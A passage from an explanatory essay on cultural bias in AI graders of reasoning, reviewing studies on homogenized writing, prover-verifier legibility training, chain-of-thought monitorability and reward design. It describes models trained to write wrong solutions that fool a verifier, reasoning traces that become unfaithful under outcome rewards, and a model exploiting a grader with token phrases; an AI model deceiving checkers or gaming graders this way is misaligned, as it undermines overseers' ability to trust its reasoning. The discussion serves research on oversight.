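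Suggestions brought Indians' writing closer to that of Americans who wrote without them (d = 0.22). The effect in the other direction was about half as large (d = 0.12). One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings and "a time filled with happiness and warmth".

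Part of the similarity in these figures comes from comparing GPT-4o with itself, because it wrote about 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. The main statistical test also treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent although they come from 118 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The share of Indians who chose Christmas was about the same with suggestions (five of 36) as without them (three of 24).

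Even if we accept its results, the experiment doesn't show that people changed how they think. Participants didn't write again later without suggestions, so we don't know whether the new style lasted. And someone who describes Diwali in generic English may still attribute a student's falling marks to her circumstances.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, studied the structure of essays, which is closer to reasoning. They had a language model rewrite 1,375 student essays using three different instructions. The rewritten essays were better, but the variation in how they held together fell by 70–78%. However, their perspectives became more varied, and specific instructions also increased the variety in depth of argument. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study doesn't show what students learn from a model. Some of the drop in variation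 may also be harmless, if it came from badly connected essays becoming well connected.

People can also converge because they've learned something. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatting with GPT-5.2 made people's choices more alike by 0.24 standard deviations. But using AI also made people more accurate on tasks with right answers.

### The case for explicit steps

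The harm is uncertain, but explicit reasoning has the clear benefit that other people can check it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to solve school arithmetic problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

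The researchers then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was right. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that also convinced the verifier. Half the time, the larger model instead had to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, which gave the verifier practice at spotting subtle errors. As training went on, people became better at judging the honest solutions. The model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

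Readable reasoning also helps people supervise models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan without reasoning about it in writing, someone who reads the trace can catch the plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore tests whether a person can read and follow the trace. A trace can pass this test without being a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing faithfulness separately.

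All this supports explicit reasoning, which need not be analytic. The second colleague's account of the student is as readable as the first's, so a grader could require readable reasoning without preferring a ranked list. Analytic writing may still be somewhat easier to check, because a reader can test each claim separately. To check whether losing her friend made chemistry harder for the student, a reader has to establish that she lost the friend, that chemistry became harder for her, and that the first led to the second.

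Readable steps can also make people less critical. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people predict whether job candidates would be hired, with recommendations from an AI. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew the AI didn't have. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden and over 81% of the time when they could read it. Participants who could read the reasoning also made less use of the personality rating, which improved their accuracy by 15 to 16 percentage points, compared with 18.2 points when the reasoning was hidden.

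Another defence of current graders is that validity doesn't depend on who is reasoning, so a grader that rejects an invalid proof isn't imposing Western culture. This defence doesn't extend to open questions.

Trying to correct the bias could also do harm. A grader for "East Asian reasoning" would apply a stereotype to everyone in the region, although psychological research supports only moderate average differences and some of the main findings have replicated poorly. It might also get the direction of the difference wrong, since the Chinese teachers in Cai's study preferred general methods and exact notation. Sourati and colleagues describe how models caricature groups when asked to speak for them. When one model was asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, its response began with a remark about possibly not being able to see the details of the US–Mexican border.

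### Reward only the answer

The simplest remedy is to reward correct answers and ignore the reasoning, as DeepSeek largely did with R1-Zero. Any style that spread would then do so because it produced more right answers.

The cost is that the written reasoning may become useless to readers. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on each of 40 tasks and measured two properties of its traces. The first is whether the answer depends on the trace. They cut the trace off at every possible point, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full trace:

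causal importance = average difference between the two probabilities, over all cut-off points

The published formula uses a standard measure of the distance between probabilities instead of simple subtraction. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts writing, the result is close to zero. The second property is whether the trace is sufficient on its own. Another model is given the trace with the answer removed and is asked for the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. If it gives the same answer both times, the trace is sufficient.

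Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On a task about manipulating matrices, for example, the model could become more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to prevent this. One is to first train the model on a small set of good traces, though these could also teach it their writers' style. The other is to add both measures to the reward, which made the traces more useful without reducing accuracy. The second method seems less likely to favour analytic reasoning, because neither measure requires a list of separate causes.

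Open questions, which have no checkable answer, need some other remedy.

### Let several traditions set the criteria

Developers could ask people from several traditions to write the criteria and score the answers. But if they average the scores, they lose the disagreement that made it worth asking several groups. The scores that Wang and Cai collected for the two solutions to the hats problem show how much the result depends on how a grader combines them. The table uses scores from the American teachers and the Chinese elementary teachers, who scored out of 4.

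| How the grader combines the two groups' scores | Equation | Drawing | Equation's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.75 | 3.51 | 0.24 |
| Lower score | 3.73 | 3.17 | 0.56 |
| Higher score | 3.77 | 3.85 | −0.08 |

Taking the lower of the two groups' scores favours whatever both groups accept, which here is the equation. Taking the higher score gives full credit to an approach that either group values, but it also lets through anything that either group tolerates. For instance, "1 + 2 = 3 + 3 = 6" would keep the high score that the American teachers gave it.

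A compromise would be to use the lower score for errors and the higher one for everything else, in line with Hershcovich and colleagues' proposal to judge errors and plausibility separately. This would work only if the groups agreed on what an error is, and they don't agree about that string. Sourati and colleagues also mention training methods that adjust the reward to give minority preferences more weight, but doubt that these methods produce real pluralism.

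Recruiting several groups of experts is expensive but possible, as HealthBench showed, though developers would also have to measure each scorer's preferences.

### Audit the grader

A developer could measure a grader's style gap with the matched solutions described earlier, separately for each kind of question, and then correct for it:

corrected score = original score − gap × how analytic the answer is (from 0 to 1)

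With a gap of 0.10, a fully analytic answer's score would fall from 0.70 to 0.60, the same score as an equally good holistic answer.

The correction requires a second grader to rate how analytic each answer is, and a model in training could learn to exploit that grader, for instance by adding "everything here is connected" to a list of separate causes. If the matched solutions weren't really equal in quality, the correction would also penalise answers for being better. It is therefore safer to use an audit to choose between graders, or to find the criterion causing the gap, than to adjust every score automatically.

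Think-as-Locals has a grader write down local preferences before it judges. This improves cultural knowledge, but using it to correct a bias in reasoning style would be risky, because the grader would be guessing how a whole population thinks.

### Reward more than one route

Instead of deciding which style is best, a developer can reward a model for finding several good ones. A simple version adds a bonus of 0.3 for each route to the solution and divides it equally among the correct answers that take that route:

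reward for a correct answer = 1 + 0.3 / (number of correct answers by the same route)

Suppose a model writes eight correct answers, six using algebra and two using pictures. Each algebraic answer gets a reward of 1.05 and each pictorial one gets 1.15. The pictorial answers score above the average of 1.075, so training makes them more common until the two methods are equally frequent and the advantage disappears. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however original it is.

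Researchers have tried similar ideas on writing. Sourati and colleagues describe one method that trains models on several good responses to each prompt, and another that gives extra weight to responses that are both rare and good. They warn that the resulting variety may be superficial, that methods promoting novelty often reduce coherence, and that moving too far from the training text can lead to fabricated content. For reasoning, someone also has to decide what counts as a different route, because renaming a variable from x to y shouldn't earn a bonus.

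Variety can also come from using more than one assistant. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with one assistant, or with both Claude and ChatGPT in different roles. For argumentative essays, one of the two raised counterarguments while the other focused on logic and evidence. The ideas in different people's essays had an average similarity of 0.735 when they wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. These differences are small, and the difference between one assistant and two wasn't statistically reliable (p = 0.065). Using either one or two assistants improved the essays, but people with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

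### Draw solutions from several languages

In *Best-of-L*, Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026) had models solve the same school mathematics problem once in each of eight languages. A single grader then scored the eight solutions and picked the highest-scoring one. The researchers had trained this grader on about 88,000 solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right, so no one had to define a good step.

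Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B reached 92.4% accuracy with this method, compared with an average of 81.3% across the languages when the grader chose among eight solutions in one language. The six models that Rajaee and colleagues tested gained between 7 and 13 percentage points from the method.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the 81.3% includes languages in which the model is weak, while the mixed set always includes a solution in English, its strongest language. Eight solutions in English did better than one in each of eight languages. Mixing languages beat English only when the model wrote fewer solutions. Rajaee and colleagues suggest that a larger set of English solutions already covers a wide range of reasoning.

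The method chooses among finished solutions, so it doesn't change how the model reasons. Rajaee and colleagues didn't examine whether the reasoning in the solutions differed by language. A model can reason the same way in two languages and still get the problem wrong in one of them because of an arithmetic error.
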